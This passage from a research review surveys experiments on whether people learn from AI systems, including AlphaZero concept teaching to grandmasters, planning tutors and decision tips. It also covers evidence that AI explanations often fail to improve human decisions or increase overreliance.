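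The Human-AI Gap doesn't account for this difficulty, because it scores every move as if the AI were going to play the rest of the game. It would count the quiet move as a 20-point mistake. On this measure, a Go professional who avoided AlphaGo's ideas because they were too hard to handle would look like someone who had learned nothing from them.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess programs that account for a weaker partner. They observe that people often follow a program's recommendation and then don't know how to continue. In one test, each side had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which would play it. The partners couldn't consult each other. The weak program, Maia, imitates people at roughly the 20th percentile on a popular chess website.

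One of the new programs considers the four ways the next two coin tosses could fall and picks the move with the best average result. Paired with Maia, it scored about 66 per cent against a team of Leela and Maia, counting a draw as half a win. Alone against Leela in ordinary chess, it scored only 14 per cent. The average cost of each move, in percentage points of winning chances, shows how a weaker player made a better partner:

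| Team | Strong partner's loss per move | Maia's loss per move |
|---|---|---|
| Leela and Maia | 1.16 | 4.21 |
| New program and Maia | 1.37 | 3.37 |

The new program lost 0.21 more points per move than Leela, but its partner lost 0.84 fewer than Leela's partner. Part of the 0.84-point difference came from traps the new program set for Leela's partner, so the figure doesn't measure only how much the program helped its own partner. Weaker play alone doesn't explain the program's success, because a second copy of Maia in the strong partner's place was less successful.

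Hamade and colleagues call a strong player's action interpretable if a weaker one can follow it up effectively. The definition is useful because it tests understanding through what the weaker player does next and doesn't require anyone to state a reason. But all the weak players in their tests were programs.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tried a similar idea on people. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict both a player's moves and how often players of that rating go on to win. For a single piece of advice, the benefit of move *a* in position *s* is

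Δ(*s*, *a*) = *Q*ᴴ(*s*, *a*) − *V*ᴴ(*s*).

*V*ᴴ is the result the person can expect if they play on as usual. *Q*ᴴ is the result they can expect if they first make move *a* and then play as usual. The best advice is the move with the largest Δ. Stockfish instead looks for the move that gives the best result under nearly perfect play.

In simulations from 500,000 positions, weak players (rated 800) won over two percentage points more often after the tailored move than after Stockfish's. For very strong players (rated 2400), the difference was about 0.3 points. The researchers then had 20 club players play 600 games that started just after a recommended move. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the tailored moves, and the difference in the weakest group was more than 35 percentage points. There was no difference for players rated between 2000 and 2400. The researchers had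 picked positions where they expected a gap of at least 20 points, so the results show that the problem exists for weaker players but don't measure how often it comes up.

In simulated games at a rating of 800, tailored advice was better than Stockfish's moves until the program was choosing about half of the player's moves. At 2400, it was better only up to one move in twenty. With more frequent help, Stockfish's moves did better because enough of them were played to carry out its plans. Copying an AI occasionally can therefore give worse results than copying it all the time.

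### How a machine's strategy survives among people

People also copy each other, so an AI's strategy might spread widely from a few people who saw it. A technique can even improve as it spreads without anyone understanding it. Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi showed this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a track. Its speed depended on the position of weights on its spokes. Each participant saw the previous person's last attempts and then tried to build a faster wheel. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but the participants' understanding of what made a wheel fast did not improve. They could still make faster wheels because they could see the speed of each attempt and keep whatever worked.

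An algorithm's solution can be lost as people copy it from one another. In an experiment published in 2022, Levin Brinkmann and others placed an algorithm in chains of people solving a planning problem. The people directly after the algorithm did better, but the improvement soon disappeared further down the chain, apparently because people returned to their usual preferences.

A larger experiment had a different result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network. A cautious player could earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 each, which could earn up to 2,650. People dislike losses, and only one of the 600 participants in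 groups without a machine discovered the strategy. A program learned it in under five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were trained programs. Each participant in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. The participant watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same network alone. Participants saw how many points each move earned, but they received no explanation and none of the program's evaluations of other moves.

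In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, at least some people used the strategy in every later generation, although only the first of those generations could watch a machine directly. In the other six, the strategy died out. Each network was new to the participant, so they couldn't have succeeded by repeating a memorised route. The advantage over the all-human populations shrank from about 405 points in the first generation after the machines to 229 in the last.

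The result disproves the strongest form of the claim, that people can't learn a better strategy from an AI's actions alone. But some participants seem to have understood the strategy as well as copied it. In each later generation, roughly 30 to 50 per cent wrote in their own words that a player should accept losses. Those notes weren't passed on, so the writers must have worked the idea out from the moves and the points, or from their own practice. Others may have used the strategy without being able to describe it.

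Brinkmann and colleagues also designed the task so that this could happen. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without a machine, and strategies that required long, exact sequences were too hard to learn and pass on. The final version therefore uses a strategy of intermediate difficulty. In simulations, a strategy died out if it was difficult to teach, or if luck affected scores so much that learners couldn't tell who was doing well.

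It is much harder to tell in Go whether a copied move helps. Suppose an AlphaGo opening move raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. The player would need about 4,800 games with the new move, and as many with the old one, to distinguish a difference of that size from chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Players couldn't tell from AlphaGo's victories either, because they didn't know which of its hundred or so moves in a game had made the difference. Win rates may therefore have helped professionals simply by showing them which moves were worth copying, even if they never understood the reasons.

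### When copying is enough

If a better AI will be available for every later decision, a person can copy it throughout and let it handle the follow-up.

Copying a single decision also works when the next steps are easy or familiar. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a cockpit alert that tells a pilot to change course to avoid a collision. The pilot has no time to weigh alternatives and already knows how to fly the plane afterwards. A chess player who copies one sharp move, however, must be strong enough to work out the continuation.

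A copied strategy can improve unaided performance only if it is short enough to remember and works in situations the person can recognise. "Accept early losses" meets both requirements in the network game. Many corner sequences in Go do too, so the tests there could not rule out memorisation. The cut that depends on a stone in the far corner fails the second requirement, because a person can't tell from the move when it will work.

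People also need some way to tell that the new strategy is better, or they will return to their old habits. Fast, reliable results can show this, as with the wheels and the networks. When results are slow or depend heavily on luck, people need a score from the AI or well-founded trust in it. Even then, learners do better to try a problem before copying the AI if they could plausibly solve it themselves.

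Much of what strong game programs have learned depends too heavily on the position to meet these conditions. For this reason, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) gave chess grandmasters AlphaZero's calculated continuations as well as its moves, then tested the grandmasters on new positions.

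## Which explanations have taught people what an AI knows?

In experiments, people have learned planning habits and simple rules from AI systems and kept using them after the help ended. They have also learned more from explanations that compare the AI's choice with a likely human one than from explanations that only justify the AI's choice. In nearly all these experiments, the researchers already knew the best strategy and could state the lesson. There is less evidence that people can learn something from an AI that nobody has put into words, and it comes from four chess grandmasters.

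### AlphaZero's ideas and four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for chess ideas inside AlphaZero and then tried to teach them.

Before AlphaZero's network outputs a move, it turns the position into thousands of numbers, which make up its internal activity. An idea such as "White controls more space" often corresponds to a direction in this activity, meaning that if each number is multiplied by a fixed weight and the results are added up, the total is higher when the idea is present. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas take the same form.

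To find a direction without knowing what it stands for, they compared two lines of play from AlphaZero's search: the one it chose and one it rated worse. They looked for a list of weights **v**, most of them zero, such that

**v**·**z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ₜ for every step *t*.

Here **z**⁺ₜ is the internal activity at step *t* of the chosen line, and **z**⁻ₜ is the activity at the same step of the rejected line. AlphaZero's choice led to at least as much of whatever **v** measures as the rejected line did. The inequality is reversed for plans that prevent something. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

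Many directions found in this way are familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To check whether an idea could be taught, the researchers used an early training version of AlphaZero as a student. The student agreed with the full program on fewer than a fifth of the positions where the idea applied. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, and it improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate directions.

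They then tested each direction for novelty by trying to rebuild it from the patterns that appear in AlphaZero's network when it processes human games, and again from those that appear when it processes its own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games consistently produced the closer match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the directions left. This suggests that the remaining ideas are rare in the moves people play, though a grandmaster may have considered such an idea many times and rejected it.

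All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four ideas in three stages, with four puzzles per idea at each stage. They first chose a move in every puzzle without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and continuation. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same ideas, again without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

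| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

The grandmasters never saw a name or description for any idea. They had moves and variations, much as Go players do with Lizzie, but they couldn't try their own moves and see AlphaZero's reply. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future work.

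The improvement is less certain than the paper implies. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times its standard error. But scores rose for 8 ideas, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error can't be much below 0.3. That makes the gain less than three times its standard error, though it is still probably not due to luck.

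A more serious problem is that the study had no control group. AlphaZero's answers were often surprising, so after a dozen puzzles a grandmaster may have learned just to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues accept that this priming could explain part of the gain, though they think top players look for unusual moves anyway. They could have tested for priming without recruiting anyone else. Each grandmaster studied different ideas, so the final test could have included puzzles for ideas that the player had not been taught. If scores had risen just as much on those puzzles, that would have shown that the players had learned a general habit rather than AlphaZero's particular ideas.

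### Did the grandmasters lack ideas or calculation?

In the Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger doubts that missing ideas were the main obstacle. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The only difference on the board is the position of Black's pawn, but it leaves Black's king more exposed. Three moves after the retreat, White can come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

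Every grandmaster knows the idea of provoking a weakness, but to see why it works in this position, a player has to find the queen sacrifice at the end of the line. The blogger therefore suspects that the grandmasters missed such moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, even when they know the relevant concepts.

This explains the low scores before teaching well, but it explains the improvement less well, since the players are unlikely to have become much better at calculating during the study. The examples may instead have changed which moves they thought worth calculating. On the idea behind the bishop puzzle, one grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before teaching and two of four afterwards. Knowing where to look is useful, as the chess experiment with attention signals also suggested. But without a control group, we can't tell whether the players learned to look for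 this particular idea or for strange moves in general.

Even the researchers had trouble saying what the puzzles for this idea had in common. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. If AlphaZero is similar, a familiar label for an idea from its deeper layers might teach players the wrong thing.

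### Correcting how people plan

AlphaZero's lines showed the grandmasters good moves, but not how to search for them. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to teach people how to search.

Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps, collecting or losing money at each location. Each amount was hidden until a participant paid a dollar to reveal it. The amounts ranged from −4 to 4 dollars on the first step, from −8 to 8 on the second and from −48 to 48 on the third. Because people had to click to see an amount, their clicks showed how they planned. An algorithm computed the best way to plan, which is to look at the final locations first and, on finding a 48, go there without checking anything else.

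A computer tutor then scored each click:

loss(*b*, *c*) = max *Q*(*b*, *c*′) − *Q*(*b*, *c*).

Here *b* is what the participant knows so far, *c* is the click, and *Q* is the result they can expect, after paying for information, if they make that click and plan perfectly from then on. The maximum is over all the clicks *c*′ they could have made. The loss works like the Human-AI Gap, but applies to a step in planning instead of the final decision. After a poor click, the participant had to wait and saw which click would have been better.

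Other participants received feedback only on their moves, such as "You should have gone left", or no feedback at all. Everyone then took a test without feedback. Someone choosing paths at random would score 0, and a score of 100 is roughly the best possible. Each row of the table is a separate experiment.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
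| Longer task | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer task, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Task with no obvious pattern | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In these experiments, the people who received feedback on their moves come closest to someone who sees only an AI's decisions. They made their own choice and then learned what the right one was. In the first four tests, they did no better, within the margin of error, than people who had practised without feedback. This makes sense because the amounts changed every time, so "go left" was correct only for that web, while "look at the far end first" worked on every web in the basic task.

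In the road-trip task, people looked up hotel prices and had to finish in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so checking them first was again a good strategy. Nearly everyone taught this strategy had used it by the end of training, but on the road trip they used it only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for people who had received feedback on their moves. The two groups' scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

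A further experiment separated the two parts of the tutor's feedback, which were a waiting-time penalty and a display of the better click. People who got both scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for people who got no feedback. Those who got only the penalty scored 77.7, and those who saw only the better click scored 71.8, slightly below the no-feedback group. So showing people the best next step in planning was not enough to teach it. The penalty may have made them pay attention to the correction, but the experiment didn't test why it helped.

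### Rules that fit in a sentence

A tutor that checks every click is hard to build for most real work. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) tried to reduce an AI's strategy to a single tip. Participants ran a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server to finish four burgers as fast as possible.

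The researchers first recorded people playing without tips. For each possible rule ρ, their algorithm went through these games and replaced the player's action wherever the rule applied. It chose the rule with the highest average value of

Σₜ *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ ⊕ ρ),

where *s*ₜ is the state of the kitchen at step *t* and *a*ₜ ⊕ ρ is the player's action after any replacement. *Q*\* is the result that would follow if the player then made no more mistakes. The algorithm therefore favours rules that correct costly errors over rules that correct common but harmless ones.

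In the harder version of the game, the chef left after two rounds. The algorithm's tip was "Server should cook twice". Earlier players had voted for "Server should cook once", which is wrong. A simpler algorithm, which searched only for actions common in the best strategy, produced the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice".

People who saw the algorithm's tip needed 37.1 steps in the last round, close to the minimum of 34, and 19 per cent of them played perfectly. In each of the other groups, including the one without a tip, fewer than 1 per cent did. The plating tip made people slower than no tip, even though it was part of the best strategy. It applied to the end of the game, when people could save little time.

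Many participants distrusted the successful tip because the server cooks slowly, and they had just spent two rounds learning to keep the server from cooking. At first, participants given this tip followed it much less often than others followed the tip that people had chosen. One wrote, "I did not listen to it at first because I didn't believe" it would help. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, as people tried it and saw their times improve. Others tried it, did worse and gave it up, perhaps because they hadn't adjusted the rest of their plan.

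People who saw the tip also picked up parts of the best strategy that it didn't mention, such as having the server chop once. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that people learned more than the tip contained. Some of these changes may have followed automatically from the tip, because a server who is busy cooking leaves other work for the sous-chef. The tip also stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment measured how well people performed with help, although a four-word rule is easy to remember.

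Other researchers have designed aids meant to stay in view. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) turned learned strategies into flowcharts, which improved people's planning more than conventional feedback on performance did. But users had to think of a step themselves and then check it against the flowchart. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a flowchart with instructions that list the steps in order. They asked 42 people to follow one or the other. Those with the instructions made 85 per cent of their clicks correctly and took 21 seconds on average, compared with 69 per cent and 32 seconds for those with the flowchart. In a second experiment, algorithm-generated instructions helped people plan road trips and choose mortgages. Becker and colleagues showed that people can follow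 a machine's strategy when it is well worded, but they didn't test what people could do once the instructions were gone.

### What remains when the advice is gone

In *Algorithmic Advice*, a talk on work with Philippe Blaettchen, Sinchaisri (2026) described two experiments that did remove the advice. Participants drove an electric car along a route with uncertain traffic and chose where to stop and how much to charge. Each stop added 30 minutes, charging slowed as the battery filled, and running out of charge added 300 minutes.

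Some participants received precise advice, such as "charge 35 per cent". Others received broad advice, such as to charge just enough for this segment and the next one. In the first experiment, with 102 people, precise advice worked better while it was available. After the advice stopped, 55 per cent of those who had received precise advice kept to the best strategy, compared with 76 per cent of those who had received broad advice.

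In the second experiment, with 400 people, those who had received broad advice again did better than those who had received precise advice when the new route resembled the old one. On a completely different route, the kind of advice made no difference. The researchers also gave some participants a one-sentence reason, for example that charging for two segments at once saves a stop. People who had received precise advice with a reason later did about as well as those who had received broad advice.

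Sinchaisri concludes that people learn by working out how to apply a principle, not from the information in the advice. One result supports this, because people learned more from the broad advice without the phrase "assuming worst-case traffic", even though the phrase added information. The result with reasons fits his conclusion less well, because a reason adds information while the precise advice still does the calculation for the user. A simpler reading is that a number alone taught people too little about when to use it, and that either a principle or a reason could teach them more.

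He also reported a pilot study with 60 students, who chose where to park a food truck. In later rounds without advice, students who had received it 10 per cent of the time earned more than students who had received it 90 per cent of the time. The first group may have learned more because they had to make most of the earlier decisions themselves.

### Comparing the AI's choice with a likely human one

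A correct explanation may not address the learner's mistake. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*).

Participants recommended exercise for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, rarely exercises, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI chose Pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates, including that it is gentle and that Natalie could do it indoors and in a group. The contrastive explanation compared Pilates with resistance training, which might build more muscle but would do less for her flexibility.

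The AI in this experiment was a scoring rule that the researchers had written with an exercise scientist. It gave each exercise a score Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is how well the exercise suits the person on point *i*, such as intensity or a particular goal, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that point. The AI's choice P beats the likely human choice Q by

Σ *w*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ(P) − *g*ᵢ(Q)).

The explanation covers only the points on which one exercise suits the person better than the other. A second model, trained on earlier participants' answers, predicted Q. A language model then turned the comparison into prose and added some general knowledge. The comparison itself is faithful because it comes directly from the rule that made the choice.

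The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. People who saw explanations comparing the AI's choice with the predicted human choice improved their independent decisions significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. Their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning.

A third group saw the AI's choice compared with a randomly chosen exercise. This group improved less, but the difference was only marginally significant. Much of the benefit could therefore come from comparing any two options, rather than from explanations that anticipate people's mistakes.

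### What the lessons had in common

| Task | What learners received | Did they choose first? | Was the help gone at the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | AlphaZero's moves and variations | Yes | Yes |
| Spider's web | Corrections to their planning | Yes | Yes |
| Kitchen | One rule | No | No |
| Following a strategy | A flowchart or instructions | No | No |
| Electric car | An amount or a principle, some with a reason | No | Yes |
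| Exercise advice | A comparison between two choices | In one group | Yes |

Choosing first doesn't guarantee that people learn, and it doesn't seem to be essential either. In the spider's web task, people chose a path before hearing which move was right and still gained nothing measurable from the feedback. In the exercise experiment, one group gave their own answer before seeing it compared with the AI's. This group didn't learn significantly more or less than people who saw the predicted answer straight away, and they felt less competent and less in control.

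Yet the chess students who could reveal the best move before choosing learned much less than those who couldn't. The two results are compatible if learners mainly need something to compare the AI's answer with. This can be their own attempt, or perhaps a good prediction of what they would have chosen, but a student who reveals the best move before choosing has neither.

Beginners gained little from being told the right action. They did better when they also learned where to look, how two options differed or what the action was for. The grandmasters improved with moves and variations alone, perhaps because they could work out much of this themselves.

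Most of the successful lessons were also short. In the version of the spider's web with no obvious pattern, the best strategy was too complicated for one simple rule. Corrections still raised scores from 59 to 77, but people used a strategy close to the best one only 17 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent without feedback. This suggests that practice with corrections can teach at least part of a longer strategy. It is unknown whether this would work for something as complicated as AlphaZero's chess, because the method requires someone to work out the right way to plan as well as the right move.

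In the planning, kitchen and driving games, the researchers could calculate the best strategy exactly, and in the exercise task they wrote the scoring rule themselves. These experiments therefore tested how to teach a known strategy. With a program like AlphaZero, researchers must first find out what there is to teach. They face the same problem when drawing lessons from medical images. A language model can tutor people in words, but it still has to teach the right lesson.

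Another drawback of short rules is that people may apply them too widely. When Callaway and colleagues moved participants to an environment where looking at the far end first had no particular advantage, the participants kept doing it. The researchers think tutors like theirs should not be used in the real world until someone finds a way to teach people when a strategy applies.

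## Why do explanations often fail to improve decisions?

Most experiments on explained AI advice test how well people decide with the AI's help, not what they learn from it. They usually give some people only a recommendation and others the same recommendation with an explanation. In most of these comparisons, the explanation did little to improve people's decisions. In several, it led people to follow the AI's wrong recommendations more often, which researchers call overreliance.

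A short formula shows how people can follow an AI more and decide no better. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases,

accuracy = *p*·*A* + (1 − *p*)·*R*.

Suppose an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and people accept 80 per cent of its correct answers and replace half of its wrong answers with the right one. They will be right 71 per cent of the time. If an explanation leads them to accept 84 per cent of the correct answers but replace only 40 per cent of the wrong ones with the right one, they will still be right about 71 per cent of the time. To do better, they need an explanation that helps them tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

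### What the experiments found on average

In an early test, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation, which was a short rule naming the facts that determined the prediction. People predicted incomes better with the AI's prediction than without it, but adding the explanation made no significant difference. Neither helped people predict reoffending. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were right more often than the AI, and four of those had seen explanations.

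Two other studies from the same period reached similar conclusions. Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. People did better with the AI's advice, but adding explanations didn't improve their decisions further and made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked became better at predicting its output, but this evidently didn't teach them when to overrule it. They didn't follow it more closely when that would have helped, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to look at.

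Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Giving people explanations did not significantly change either result. The experiments' tasks and participants varied widely, so explanations may have helped in some of them.

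Vaccaro and colleagues found that the relative skill of people and the AI mattered much more than explanations did. They describe a team that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, experts will be poor at spotting the rare mistakes of an AI much stronger than they are.

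Language models have since made it easy to attach a fluent explanation to any recommendation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o about incomes and school results. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In a further, unplanned analysis, people with explanations accepted more of both the wrong and the right predictions.

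*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small benefit. The odds of a correct decision were about 16 per cent higher with an explanation, and the two comparisons behind that figure showed gains of 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. People corrected the AI's mistakes about as often with an explanation as without one. The overall result is barely significant, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.049.

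The two 2026 results are compatible, because Marusich and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points. They gave each kind of advice to 80 people, who made 20 decisions each, so chance alone gives the difference between two groups a standard error of at least 1.6 points. Adding an explanation to a recommendation probably helps a little in some settings and not at all in others, and an average gain of more than a few points looks unlikely.

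### Two experiments in real organisations

Participants in online experiments usually have little experience of the task and little to lose. Two teams have studied people who made such decisions for a real organisation.

In 2022 DeStefano, Kellogg, Menietti and Vendraminelli described an experiment at a large fashion company, where staff decide how many units of each product to send to each shop. The staff received recommendations from two algorithms that performed about equally well. They could follow how one algorithm reached its numbers, but the other was opaque. When the staff felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the opaque algorithm's recommendations, and their decisions turned out better.

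The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. Staff who could see how a recommendation came about tended to think they had found a flaw in it, and changed the number. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the staff believed they understood a complicated process better than they did. Staff couldn't troubleshoot the opaque algorithm in this way, and knowing that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it reassured them.

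This experiment compared two algorithms that worked differently, and so must often have recommended different quantities, rather than one recommendation with and without an explanation. The colleagues' involvement may also have mattered as much as the opacity. The experiment is better evidence that people overestimate how well they understand a simple model than that companies should hide how their models work.

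The second experiment took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, recruited 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which of 48 entries to a health equity competition were good enough to go on to the next stage. Some criteria were factual and others were matters of opinion. Screeners worked alone in one condition, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry in another, and saw both the recommendation and a written rationale in the third. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of the three conditions.

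Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI help, with or without rationales. The rationales made no difference when GPT-4 objected on a matter of fact, but screeners followed its objections on matters of opinion 12 percentage points more often if they had read a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. This is worrying because a screener can look up whether an entry meets a factual requirement but cannot check a well-written opinion that way.

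The researchers assessed the screeners' decisions by comparing them with experts' in-depth evaluations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Adding rationales did not improve the decisions further, and may have led screeners to reject more ideas that were promising but unconventional. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a newer version of the paper reports that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. It also reports that rationales substantially increased the number of entries that screeners rejected but the experts would have passed.

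According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's about 75 per cent of the time both with and without rationales, compared with 54 per cent when they worked alone. So the rationales seem to have made decisions worse mainly by changing which recommendations people followed. Screeners became particularly willing to accept advice to reject, including when it was wrong. Wrong rejections are a serious error in early screening because a later stage can still catch a weak entry that got through, but it never sees a strong entry that was rejected.

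The size of the harm is uncertain because a few unusual entries could have a large influence on it. The screeners made 3,002 decisions, but on only 48 entries, and wrongful rejections of this kind can come only from the entries that GPT-4 wrongly recommended failing. The benchmark was also the opinion of four experts, not how the projects eventually fared. Successive versions of the study differ on whether advice with rationales is better than no advice, but all the versions that measure quality report that the rationales did not improve on the recommendation alone.

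### Why reasons can make people less careful

People are used to judging competence by how well someone explains a choice. Someone who gives a clear reason has usually thought about the question, so a clear reason is decent evidence that the answer is right. It is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can write an equally clear reason for a wrong answer.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. They had 27 students solve visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a pattern. The students answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

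| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation led to a small but statistically significant rise in their confidence, and did not improve their accuracy.

Lane and colleagues also found that screeners were more likely to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. But in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people relied on the AI less after an extremely persuasive explanation than after a neutral one, perhaps because the exaggerated wording put them off.

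An explanation can also make people overestimate their own understanding. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described this in 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated their knowledge of everyday devices such as zips lower after they had to explain step by step how the devices worked. Lane and colleagues use the same idea to explain why screeners stopped checking. The fashion company's staff had a similar illusion but overruled advice they should have taken. A false sense of understanding can therefore push people towards the AI or away from it, depending largely on whether they have an opinion of their own to defend.

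People's existing beliefs also affect what they learn from an explanation. In 2023 Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz gave people predictions and showed how much each factor contributed to them. Laypeople used this information in an investment game, and property professionals used it to estimate asking prices for German apartments. The explanations changed people's beliefs about which factors mattered, but people updated more readily when an explanation matched what they already believed. For example, an agent who thinks balconies add a lot to the price might become more confident after seeing an explanation that gives balconies a lot of weight, but disregard one that gives them little. Mistaken beliefs could therefore survive and even grow stronger.

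The changes also carried over to related decisions, which makes the study more relevant to learning than most in this literature. People learned something from the explanations, but what they learned wasn't always true. Similarly, a Go professional who likes large territories could go through a program's variations and remember the ones that favour territory.

### The cost of checking

These mechanisms would do little harm if people checked the AI's answers, but checking takes effort. It is worth doing only if

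(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* > *c*,

where 1 − *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose an error costs ten dollars and a check catches half of them. If the AI is wrong one time in five, each check is worth a dollar. If it is wrong one time in fifty, a check is worth ten cents, and a sensible person will skip it unless it takes only a moment. Knowledge at Wharton describes the same problem from an employer's side: the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer.

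An explanation gives people more reason to check if it lowers *c* or raises *d*, but less if it only raises their estimate of *p*. Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations don't. For example, learning that a model priced an apartment highly because of its size and location doesn't show a user whether the price is right. But if a model draws a route through a maze, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

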